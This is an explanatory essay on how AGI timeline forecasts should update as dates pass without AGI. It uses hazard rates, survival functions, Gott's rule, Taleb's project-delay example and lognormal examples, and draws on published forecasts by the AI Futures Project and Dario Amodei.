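# How to update an AGI forecast when its date passes, and whether its interval should widen

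## What does an AGI timeline forecast claim, and when has it missed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. An AGI timeline forecast estimates when it will arrive. Researchers, company heads and users of forecasting websites have published widely different estimates for years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord contrasts two of them. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Forecasts also change over time. Within five years, the average expected wait for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five. Some prominent forecasters then moved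 their dates later during 2025 and earlier again during 2026.

### One forecast, several numbers

A careful forecaster spreads her probability in a distribution over all the dates on which AGI might arrive, and keeps some for the possibility that it never does, though newspapers usually print a single year. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 she holds the following view (the numbers are illustrative).

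| Period | Probability of arrival | Probability of no AGI by the end of the period | Chance per year, if AGI has not come before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 72% | 20% |
| 2029 | 12% | 60% | 17% |
| 2030 | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 30% | about 10% |
| 2036–2045 | 20% | 10% | about 10% |
| After 2045, or never | 10% | | |

The third column is the *survival function* S(t), the probability that the event has not happened by time t. The last column is the *hazard rate* h(t), the probability per unit of time that the event happens at t, given that it has not happened before. For 2028 the hazard rate is 18% divided by 90%, or 20%, because she gives a 90% probability that AGI will not have arrived by the start of that year. In continuous time the same ratio is h(t) = f(t)/S(t), where f(t) is the probability density at t.

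Her *modal year*, the most likely one, is 2028. Her *median date*, by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, is the end of 2030. Her *80% interval* runs from the end of 2027, by which she gives it a 10% chance, to the end of 2045, by which she gives it a 90% chance. The mean, or average date, is the least useful summary because it depends heavily on the bottom row, which holds the last 10% of the probability. If that 10% lies around 2060 on average, the mean falls in 2035. If it lies around 2100, the mean falls in 2039, and if any of it stands for "never", there is no finite mean. The median is the end of 2030 in all three cases.

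In an AGI timeline forecast, the mode usually comes first, then the median, then the mean, because AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late. A distribution with much of its probability on very late dates has a *heavy tail*, and its hazard rate eventually falls.

Published forecasts have this lopsided shape too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, drew a probability curve for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord describes the curve as peaking in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding that such AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside that range. Someone who heard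 only "four years" would picture about three to five.

Forecasters often call the 80% interval a confidence interval, which is slightly misleading. In frequentist statistics, a confidence interval comes from a procedure for estimating a fixed unknown quantity, such as a population's average height, from a sample. If a researcher drew many fresh samples and applied an 80% procedure to each, about 80% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. The 80% is the procedure's long-run success rate and, strictly, not the probability that any one of those intervals contains the true value.

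Nobody can sample AGI's arrival date repeatedly, so the forecaster's 80% interval expresses a degree of belief about one date and is closer to what Bayesian statisticians call a credible interval. If she means it, she should be willing to risk four dollars to win one by betting that the date will fall inside. Others can check her only across many forecasts. She has good *calibration* if her stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of her 80% intervals contain the true value. A single AGI date is little evidence of her calibration.

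### AI 2027 and the year in its title

A well-known example of confusion between these summaries is the response to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In it, AI coding agents speed up AI research, pass the human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. But the launch post by one of the team, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the runaway phase of AI improving AI) had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the post suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile of speed.

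A forecaster with a lopsided distribution should expect her most likely year to pass without AGI. For the forecaster in the table, that year is 2028, and she gives a 72% chance that it will end without AGI. She gives a 50% chance that her median date will pass without it, and the probability falls to 10% only at the end of 2045. Ord remarks that the public is less generous and treats a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

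Around the turn of 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, had pushed back his date. The team responded in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By its account, The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old modal year with the date a new model gives when every parameter is set to its median. Those parameters came from Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland, whose values the website displayed by default. The Washington Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.

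A model's output at median parameters is a third kind of number, and it can differ noticeably from the median of the model's simulations. For example, a project might have two consecutive, independent stages, each with an exponentially distributed duration and a median of one year. If both stages take their median time, the project takes two years. But the median of the simulated runs is about 2.4 years, because a stage can take many years longer than its median but at most one year less.

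Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a slip of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of the year. Measuring from the middle of 2027 instead gives about three and a half years. The reporters were therefore right that the forecast had moved later but wrong about how far. The AI Futures Project is defending its own record here, but the launch post confirms its main point, that the median was 2028 at publication. The project also concedes that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it chose the title.

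As of December 2026, the same forecasters have returned to 2027 as a likely date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive that year, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They made this forecast after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. By "superhuman AI researcher" they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that happening in 2027 a little under 50%. Naam is much more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than the *AI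 2027* scenario projected.

### What people call a slip

Here, a *slip* means that a forecast's median date moves later. The term covers at least three different kinds of events, which look alike in a headline.

Sometimes a forecast changes only because time has passed. If 2027 ends without AGI, the forecaster in the table has to remove the 10% she placed on that year and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, which is called *conditioning on non-occurrence*. Her median moves later even though she hasn't changed her views about how AI develops.

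Intermediate milestones can also arrive late while the predicted AGI date is still in the future. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with events and found progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They call this ratio of observed to predicted speed a *pace multiplier*. If it stayed at 65%, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace from the start, and in July 2026, with more data, their preliminary figure for the multiplier rose to about 75%.

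Forecasts also change when forecasters revise their methods. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because the team had corrected its timelines model. Such revisions can also move dates earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Three things contributed: new data, a switch to a new version of METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and Kokotajlo's decision to require one-year tasks instead of three-year ones. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had added two more ways of estimating the same milestone in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue, and their dates moved slightly earlier.

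Definitions can also change within a series of forecasts. The AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's AGI medians includes a November 2020 statement about a "point of no return", a November 2023 statement about the automation of 99% of remote jobs, and later ones about matching top experts. The series is reasonable as a rough history of his views, but some of its movement may come from the changes in definition, and nobody can now say how much.

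### Whether the event has already happened

All of this assumes that people would recognise AGI when it came. Ord doubts that they will agree on the moment, and compares them to hikers climbing a mountain through cloud. The mist thickens gradually and later thins until they all agree that they are above the cloud, but at no step could they have said that they had just entered it. In this comparison, AGI is the cloud and superintelligence is the clear air above. Both concepts are useful for planning well in advance, but they are least useful around the time AGI arrives, when a forecaster needs them to decide whether a date was missed.

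Ord thinks it is already getting hard to say whether AGI has arrived. In February 2026, Nature published a comment by four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current large language models already are AGI. According to Johnson's report for their university, they argue that general intelligence requires competence across many domains and real strength within them. It does not require perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like architecture or superhuman ability, because no individual human would pass such a test. They sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary literacy and conversation; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. They say frontier models have reached the first two.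 They don't think the models' tendency to invent falsehoods weakens the argument much, since humans also have false memories and biases.

The dispute is more about whom to compare the models with than about what they can do. In the Nature comment, Chen and his co-authors ask whether a model has the flexible competence of an individual person. Kokotajlo asks whether AI is at least as good as the top experts at virtually everything, and a system could pass the first test years before the second. Ord would set the bar a bit higher than the Nature comment does, but calls the matter debatable. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) rejects the comparison with individuals altogether, arguing that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. A forecaster who had named 2030 would thus have been years too late by the Nature comment's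 standard, but AGI has not yet arrived by Kokotajlo's.

Some forecasters try to avoid the vagueness of "AGI" by using narrower events. Lifland and colleagues define the Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This is more precise than "AGI", but it depends on what a company would choose in a situation it may never face. Ord prefers large effects on the world, such as a doubled rate of technological progress or half of all people becoming permanently unemployable. Outsiders could observe these effects, but perhaps only some time after the capability had arrived.

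Amodei's statements show that a forecast can name a year and still allow for a later one. At Davos in early 2025, he said that he did not know whether it would be 2027 and that it could plausibly take longer, according to The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025). That January, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". In February, Anthropic predicted in a statement on the Paris AI summit that the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".

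As of December 2026, none of these claims has failed. The 2026–2027 window has a year left. "Most likely" may mean a probability above 50%, or only that no other pair of years is more likely. On the second reading, if the window passed without the predicted event, that would be only weak evidence against the forecast. "Possibly" rules nothing out. The only firm commitment is the outer limit, the end of 2030.

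Amodei's later statements still placed the event ahead. In January 2026, in an essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he thought that AI more capable than everyone might be only one to two years away. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) called the country of geniuses likely if AI's scaling laws continued for "only a year or two longer". Two years from June is mid-2028, about half a year past his original window, though his wording may be too loose for this arithmetic. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described a drastic acceleration since roughly the summer, and in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described AI as surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". A critical newsletter, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, cites the November essay as saying that AI cannot yet build its own successor,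 though it may be able to soon. That is a different test from being smarter than almost all humans, but it also suggests that the event was still ahead.

Others disagree about what has already begun. Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark said in October that "the singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). He meant the start of a process in which AI speeds up science, and that process can begin well before any system outdoes people at almost everything. Christiano (2026) suggests in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that AI agents better than the best humans at almost everything could come soon.

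Suppose everyone accepts one definition of AGI and agrees at the end of 2027 that it has not arrived. The forecaster in the table had put 10% of her probability on that year. Where should that 10% go, and what else in her view should change? Her 80% interval covered eighteen years, from the end of 2027 to the end of 2045. Should her new interval be wider?

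## How does a forecast change when time passes and nothing else is learned?

If 2027 passes without AGI, the forecaster in the table should raise all her remaining probabilities by the same proportion, because a year without AGI is equally compatible with all the remaining possibilities. Her 10% for 2030 becomes 11.1%, and so does her 10% for "after 2045, or never".

In symbols, let T be the date of arrival. Given that AGI has not arrived by time t, the probability that it will not arrive by some later time u is

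P(T > u | T > t) = P(T > u and T > t) / P(T > t) = S(u) / S(t).

The last step holds because an event that has not happened by u cannot have happened by t. At the start, she gave a 50% probability to no AGI by the end of 2030 and a 90% probability to no AGI by the end of 2027. Once 2027 ends without AGI, she should give 50/90, or 55.6%, to no AGI by the end of 2030. Her probability of AGI by then falls from 50% to 44.4%.

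The forecaster needs no new judgement to make this update. Caves (2008) points out in *Predicting future duration from present age* that a prior distribution already includes everything she believes about what would follow if the wait lasted this long. If she thinks that 2027 passing without AGI would be a sign of slower progress than she had assumed, that belief belongs in the original forecast as extra probability on late dates. Dividing by S(t) then gives it the right weight.

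The calculation assumes that she can tell, at the end of 2027, that AGI has not arrived. Andersen, Pohar Perme and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies*, similarly warn medical statisticians that they must be able to decide whether an event has occurred at the moment they count it. For example, investigators often confirm diabetes with a second diagnosis at least 30 days after the first, then wrongly date it back to the first. If people would recognise AGI only a year after it arrived, seeing no sign of it by the end of 2027 would rule out only an arrival by the end of 2026, and she would have to keep her 10% for another year.

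### Eight years and eight drawers

Suppose another forecaster gives 10% to each of the next eight years and leaves 20% for later or never.

| Years passed without AGI | Chance for the next year | Chance for what is left of the eight years | Chance of later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 77.8% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 6 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

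After four years without AGI, she should think AGI more likely to come in the next year than she did at the start, but less likely to come within the eight-year window at all. Those four years removed 40 of her original 100 percentage points, all from inside the window, leaving 60. The next year still has 10 points and the rest of the window, including that year, has 40, so her probability for the next year rises from 10% to 16.7% (10 out of 60) and her probability for the window falls from 80% to 66.7% (40 out of 60).

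The numbers match a search problem in Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. An assistant puts 80% of letters in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely, and leaves the other 20% somewhere else. Someone looking for a letter opens the drawers one by one and finds them empty. For n drawers and an initial probability L₀ that the letter is in the desk, the solution after i empty drawers is

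chance that it is in the desk = L₀(n − i) / (n − iL₀)

chance that it is in the next drawer = L₀ / (n − iL₀).

Few people work this out unaided, but Falk and colleagues found a version that makes it easier. The desk has ten drawers, two of them locked, and the letter is equally likely to be in any of them. After four drawers have been opened and found empty, six remain, so the chance that the letter is in the next one is one in six. Four of the six are unlocked, so the chance of finding the letter without the keys is four in six. The locked drawers represent "later or never".

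They also tell of a geneticist whose dean had said he might phone between 10 and 11 a.m. The geneticist was putting flies to sleep, one bottle at a time, to examine them under a microscope, and an interruption would have let them wake and escape. By 10:30 he thought the dean was less likely to call at all, yet he was more nervous about starting the next bottle. He was right on both counts. Similarly, a government that has waited four years without seeing AGI could reasonably become less confident that it will arrive within the eight-year window and still treat the coming year as the riskiest so far.

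When the forecaster raises her probability of AGI in the fifth year from 10% to 16.7%, she is still following her original forecast. At the start, she gave a 60% chance of reaching that year without AGI, and 16.7% of 60% is 10%.

Her chance for the window falls only because she left some probability for later or never. Sherlock Holmes, in another of the examples, leaves none, because he is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. As he smashes them and finds them empty, his confidence in the next bust rises to 100%, and his confidence that one of the six contains the pearl never falls. The rise in her next-year chance depends on her having spread the probability evenly over the window. The forecaster in the earlier table did not spread hers evenly, so her next-year chance rises from 10% to 20% when 2027 passes and is back to about 10% by the end of 2030.

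### How fast the median date moves

At time t, with no AGI so far, the median date m is the date by which the remaining probability of "not yet" has halved:

S(m) = S(t) / 2.

Statisticians call the distance from t to m the median residual lifetime, and Wang, Crawford and colleagues (2023), in *reslife*, compute it from the same identity for uses such as drug trials and insurance. To find how m moves, take logarithms of both sides, which gives log S(m) = log S(t) − log 2. The hazard rate is the speed at which log S falls, or h(t) = −d log S(t)/dt. Differentiating with respect to t therefore gives h(m) × dm/dt = h(t), and so

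dm/dt = h(t) / h(m).

The median date moves later at a speed equal to today's hazard rate divided by the hazard rate at the median date. This is because the total hazard between today and the median is always log 2, about 0.69. Each day that passes removes that day's hazard from the start of the period, so the forecaster has to add the same amount at the end. If the hazard rate at the median is half today's, the median moves two days later for each day that passes.

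With a constant hazard rate, the ratio is one, so the median moves one year later with each year that passes without AGI. If the chance of AGI is 10% in every year that begins without it, the median is always about six and a half years away. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, describes such a distribution as memoryless, meaning that the time already waited does not affect the time left, as with the decay of a radioactive particle.

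This partly answers a common complaint about forecasts that keep AGI the same number of years away. A commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030* on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled that Amodei had once put something like AGI two to three years away and still did a year and eight months later, which the commenter called suspicious. But a forecaster with a constant hazard rate and a median of two and a half years would say the same thing on both dates, and she would have given a 63% chance to twenty months without AGI. The complaint is stronger against someone who argues that AI is closing in on AGI at a steady or rising speed, because that person should normally have a rising hazard rate, which should make the remaining wait shorter as time passes.

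With a rising hazard rate, the median date still moves later, but by less than a year for each year that passes. One worked example in Wang and colleagues has a rising hazard rate, with time measured in years. The median is 4.2 years away after one year of waiting and 2.9 years away after ten, so the median date moves about 7.7 years later over those nine years.

In the eight-year example, the median starts at the end of year five and moves half a year later with each year that passes without AGI. After six such years, it is at the end of year eight. After a seventh, two thirds of the probability is on "later or never", so the median no longer falls within the eight years. If all of that probability is on "never", the forecast no longer has a median date.

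When the hazard rate is falling, the median moves later by more than a year for each year that passes, so AGI seems to get further away. In 2028 this happens to the forecaster in the earlier table. If the chance per year stays level within each of her later rows, her median moves from the end of 2030 to the start of 2032 when 2027 passes without AGI. The hazard rates in 2027 and at the median are both about 10%. In 2028 the hazard rate is about 20%, and another year without AGI moves her median to early 2034. By the end of 2030, after four years without AGI, it is in the second half of 2037. Her median was four years away when she began and is now more than six and a half years away, although she has learned only that AGI has not arrived.

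Published AGI forecasts tend to follow the same course, since those Ord collected for Forethought are consistently heavy-tailed. A forecast's hazard rate can fall even if AGI is not getting harder to reach. If the true rate is constant but unknown, each year without AGI counts more heavily against high rates than against low ones, which lowers the estimate. *A new lifetime model with decreasing failure rate* (2010) credits Proschan with a 1963 proof that any mixture of constant hazard rates has a falling hazard rate.

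In all of these cases dm/dt is above zero. It could be zero only if h(t) were zero, meaning the forecaster had given AGI no chance of arriving in the time that has just passed. A rational forecaster's median must therefore slip if she gets no other news. If the forecaster in the table still names the end of 2030 as her median on the last day of 2027, she has in effect treated that year's events as evidence strong enough to bring the date forward by about a year.

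The formula also limits how much of a published delay the passing of time can explain. Kokotajlo's forecast moved about two and a half years later over only nine months. If he thought AGI less likely per month in 2025 than around 2028, as his modal year of 2027 suggests, the passing of time explains less than nine months of that change. He must have had other reasons for the rest.

A forecaster can expect her median to slip and still have no reason to move it now. On 1 January 2027, the forecaster in the table gives a 90% chance that her median will have moved a year later by December. In the other 10% of cases, AGI arrives in 2027, years ahead of her median. Her probability of AGI by the end of 2030 therefore has a 90% chance of falling to 44.4% and a 10% chance of rising to 100%. The weighted average is 50%, which is her current probability. A well-calibrated forecaster should expect her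 median to slip often and AGI to arrive surprisingly early on occasion.

### Taleb's late project

*Project delays and Extremistan* (2010), a post on a petroleum-engineering blog, quotes in full a much more dramatic example from *The Black Swan* by the writer Nassim Taleb. People expect a project to finish in 79 days. If it is unfinished on day 79, Taleb expects it to need another 25 days. On day 90 he expects it to need another 58, on day 100 another 89, on day 119 another 149, and on day 600 another 1,590. He chose 79 because a newborn girl can expect to live 79 years. In the same passage, which *the character of prediction errors* (2013) also reproduces, he says that a person's expected remaining life, unlike a project's expected remaining time, gets shorter with age.

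In Taleb's figures, each further day of delay adds about three days to the expected remaining time, so the expected finishing date moves about four days later. He does not state this rule in the passage. If it holds between his figures as well, the chance that the project is still unfinished falls as a power of time, with an exponent of about 4/3. In that case, the tail is very heavy, the hazard rate keeps falling, and the variance of the total duration is infinite.

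But these are averages, and a few extremely late projects dominate them. With the same tail, the median remaining time on day 600 is only about 360 days, compared with an average of 1,590. The median finishing date moves about 1.7 days later for each day that passes. Such long projects are also rare, since only about one in 250 of those unfinished on day 79 would still be unfinished on day 600. Someone who reports median dates for AGI should therefore expect a much smaller effect than Taleb's numbers suggest, even if she believes the tail is as heavy as his.

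The example assumes that project durations are what Taleb calls scalable, meaning that there is no natural limit to how long a project can take and that extreme delays aren't vanishingly rare. It also assumes that the observer knows nothing about the project except that it is unfinished. A manager who can see that only the painting remains should not expect another 1,590 days.

The passage offers no data, and not all late projects look like this. The blog post also quotes a review by the management scholars Gino and Pisano, who describe a "90% syndrome" in product development: a project gets about 90% of the way on schedule, stalls, and ends up taking about twice the planned time. They suspect that over-optimistic planning is part of the cause, because uncertainty alone should make projects early as well as late. The blogger replies that uncertainty about the pace of work is enough to produce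 the skew toward lateness. If Gino and Pisano are right, the schedule was a poor forecast from the start, and conditioning on it would carry its optimism forward.

### Gott's rule

Taleb's example starts with an expected duration, but a rule proposed by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott uses only how long something has lasted so far. Gott thought of it in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. If his visit came at a random moment in the Wall's existence, there was a 50% chance that it came in the middle half. The Wall would last another three times its current age if he was at the start of that half, and another third of its age if he was at the end. He therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between about two and a half and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

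*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) gives the 95% version. Someone who observes a thing at a random moment in its lifetime has a 95% chance of being in the middle 95% of that lifetime, in which case its remaining time is between 1/39 and 39 times its age. More generally, the chance that something of age t lasts at least another Yt is 1/(1 + Y). With Y = 1, this is 50%, so the median remaining time always equals the age. If the thing is a wait for an event, the event's median date would move two years later for every year that passes.

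Gott (1993) justifies the rule with what he calls the Copernican principle. He argues that there are by definition only a few special places from which to observe something and many ordinary ones, so an observer is probably in an ordinary one. He applies this to moments in time as well as to places. He also names cases where it fails. For example, he would not use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see its beginning.

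Caves objects that the argument works only for someone who doesn't know the thing's age. In a large collection of things in progress, chosen without regard to age, half are in the first half of their lives, whatever the distribution of their lifetimes. Once the observer learns that a particular thing has age t, she can compare it only with things of that age, and her prediction should be S((1 + Y)t)/S(t), the ordinary conditioning formula. This equals 1/(1 + Y) for every age only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t. Someone who starts with such a distribution is claiming to have no idea whether the thing lasts for minutes or for millennia.

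Gott argues in his defence that long-lived things can be observed at more moments when they are old, so finding one young is evidence that it will be short-lived. Caves replies that an observer at a random moment is also more likely to come across a long-lived thing, and that the two effects cancel. Gott accepts that they cancel when the observer has data on how long such things last, but not when she starts from complete ignorance. They therefore disagree partly about how to express complete ignorance as a distribution, a question with no agreed answer. Both would give the data priority for anyone who has some idea of the time scale.

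Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to members of his physics department. Gott's rule gives each dog a 50% chance of reaching twice its present age. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would die before doubling its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied to a random dog from the list and that the oldest were special. By 2008 all six had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

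The rule has a good record on unselected samples. Gott applied it to the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows running on the day his paper appeared, and by 2016, according to Ord, 42 had closed, all within the predicted limits. For 313 national leaders in power on the same day, about 94% of the predictions were right. Ord explains how this record is consistent with the case of the dead dogs. If someone estimated, in every year of each person's life, that the person's remaining life would equal their present age, half of the estimates would be too high and half too low. The method would be well calibrated but still badly wrong about most infants and most ninety-year-olds.

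A baseball example is closer to the AGI case because it also concerns waiting for an event. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won the World Series for about a century, and Gott's rule gave them a 50% chance of waiting at least 99 more years. They won in 2016. Caves calculated that the probability of waiting at least 99 more years was 3.5% if each of the 30 teams had an equal chance every year. He argued only that players and owners change often enough to make another century of failure implausible, not that this model was right.

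For AGI, the rule's answer depends on when the wait began. If it began with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, it had lasted 70 years by 2026, so the rule gives a median of 70 more years and a 95% range from under two years to more than 2,700. If it began in 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer design behind today's language models, the median is nine more years. Nothing in the rule favours either starting point. Forecasters also know relevant time scales, such as how quickly computing power and investment grow and how long it takes to train a new model. Gott's remark about weddings applies to many of them too, since people ask when AGI will arrive largely because they suspect it is near.

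## When does the passing of time widen the interval?

Under Gott's rule, the 80% interval gets almost nine years wider for every year of waiting. After a ten-year wait it runs from about one to 90 more years, and after a 20-year wait from about two to 180. By contrast, a passenger whose bus is due in ten minutes, give or take three, expects it within the next few minutes once the ten minutes are up, so her interval has narrowed. In both cases the only new information is that the wait continues, but the intervals change differently because the forecasts started with differently shaped probability distributions.

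### The hazard rate at the two ends

The formula for the speed of the median works for every other point of a forecast too. Let q be the date by which a fraction p of the remaining probability will have been used up. For the lower end of the 80% interval p is 10%, and for the upper end it is 90%. Then

S(q) = (1 − p) × S(t).

The same steps as for the median, taking logarithms and differentiating, give

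dq/dt = h(t) / h(q).

The width of the interval is its upper end minus its lower end, which means that

change in width per year = h(t) × [1/h(upper end) − 1/h(lower end)].

The interval widens when the hazard rate is lower at its upper end than at its lower end, and narrows when it is higher. If the two rates are equal, the whole interval moves later without changing width. Today's hazard rate, h(t), cannot be negative, so it affects only how fast the width changes.

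The forecaster in the first table had an interval from the end of 2027, when her chance per year was about to rise to 20%, to 2045, when it was about 10%. Her interval should therefore widen a little. If she expects the chance to stay at 10% a year after 2045, a year without AGI moves the lower end to the middle of 2028 and the upper end to late 2046. The interval grows from eighteen years to eighteen and a half, and to about twenty if AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2030. If she expects only 5% a year after 2045, the first year without AGI widens it to about nineteen and a half years. Whether the interval widens, and by how much, depends on the last row of her table, which she probably thought about least.

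The same test works roughly on Kokotajlo's published curve, as Ord describes it. The curve has 10% of its probability before 2027 and 50% before 2030, which implies a chance of about 18% per year between those dates. It reaches 90% some time after 2050, so the average chance per year between 2030 and that point is below 8%. Unless the chance per year rises again towards the end of the curve, his interval should widen as years pass without AGI, even if nothing else changes his mind.

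### Five forecasts with the same median

Each forecast below has a median five years from now. The right-hand column shows the 80% interval after five years without AGI, which rules out half of each forecast's original probability.

| Forecast | Hazard rate | 80% width at the start | 80% width after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 2 years | rises | 5.1 years | 3.0 years |
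| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | rises for about nine years, then falls | 6.9 years | 6.1 years |
| Exponential | constant | 15.9 years | 15.9 years |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | rises for about three years, then falls | 16.6 years | 20.2 years |
| S(t) = 1/(1 + t/5) | falls from the start | 44.4 years | 88.9 years |

In a lognormal forecast, the logarithm of the waiting time has a normal distribution, and σ is its standard deviation. A delay of one standard deviation multiplies the wait by about 1.6 if σ is 0.5 and by about 2.7 if σ is 1. Over these five years, the interval switches from narrowing to widening as σ rises past about 0.68, where the multiplier is about two. A forecaster is therefore near the boundary if she thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the wait will be within a factor of two of her median. If she is less sure than that, her interval should be wider after five years without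 AGI than it was at the start.

At σ = 0.68, the interval narrows for a while and then widens back to its original width. Every lognormal forecast widens if the wait lasts long enough, because its hazard rate eventually falls. With σ = 0.5, the width is 6.1 years after five years without AGI and 6.3 years after ten. Statisticians call a hazard rate that rises and then falls an upside-down bathtub, a term defined in *Sufficient conditions for some transform orders based on the quantile density ratio* (2026). If someone expects AGI soon but allows for a very long wait, her forecast usually has this kind of hazard rate, and her interval can narrow for years before it widens.

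The median wait for AGI can shrink even as the interval widens. With σ = 1, the median wait falls slightly over the five years, from 5.0 to 4.8 years, while the interval grows by more than three and a half years. Reliability statisticians call the remaining time up to a chosen percentile the *percentile residual life*. In the notation above it is q − t, and it changes at a rate of h(t)/h(q) − 1. It therefore shrinks only if the hazard rate at that percentile is higher than today's, which may be true for the median but not for the 90th percentile. Much of the reliability literature uses the average remaining life instead, which *On ageing properties of lifetime distributions* (2021) defines and relates to the hazard rate. That measure suits products such as light bulbs better than AGI forecasts, whose average may be infinite.

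### Log-concave and log-convex forecasts

A forecaster can often tell from the shape of her probability density whether her interval will widen or narrow, without calculating hazard rates. A density is *log-concave* if its logarithm curves downwards everywhere, and *log-convex* if its logarithm curves upwards everywhere. A normal density is log-concave because its logarithm is a downward parabola. The logarithm of an exponential density is a straight line, which counts as both. In the tail of a log-concave forecast, the probability of each year is lower than that of the year before by a growing percentage, while in the tail of a log-convex forecast that percentage shrinks.

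Bagnoli and Bergstrom (2004), in *Log-concave Probability and its Applications*, prove that a log-concave density has a hazard rate that never falls. The hazard rate is then at least as high at the upper end of the interval as at the lower end, so the interval cannot widen. A log-convex density has a falling hazard rate if it also declines to zero at the latest possible date. This condition excludes forecasts that concentrate probability just before a deadline, as a forecast of when someone will submit a tax return might. An AGI forecast with no last possible date satisfies it.

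The variance of the remaining time follows the same pattern. Write M(t) for the average remaining time and V(t) for its variance, given no AGI by time t and assuming that both are finite. Differentiating their definitions gives

dV/dt = h(t) × [V(t) − M(t)²].

The variance therefore falls while the standard deviation of the remaining time is smaller than its average, and rises while it is larger. V(t) is also the average of M(u)² over all the dates u at which AGI might still arrive. If the average remaining time keeps shrinking as the wait continues, then M(u) is below M(t) for all later dates, V(t) is less than M(t)², and the variance falls. If the average remaining time keeps growing, the variance rises. Bagnoli and Bergstrom show that a rising hazard rate makes the average remaining time shrink. So the variance of a log-concave forecast falls as the early part is cut off, while the variance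 of a log-convex forecast with a tail that declines to zero rises. According to *Variance Residual Life Ageing Intensity Function* (2024), Launer introduced the variance of remaining life into reliability theory in 1984, along with classes of distributions for which it rises or falls.

The difference between log-concave and log-convex distributions also matters in the Roy model, an economic model of how people choose jobs. Workers go into the sector where they have a comparative advantage, which cuts off part of the distribution of skills in each sector, much as waiting cuts off the early dates of a forecast. The original model assumed normal distributions. In *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, Heckman and Honore (1990) found that most of its main results still hold with log-concave distributions but can fail with log-convex ones. One of the results that holds is that randomly assigning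 workers to sectors would make earnings less equal.

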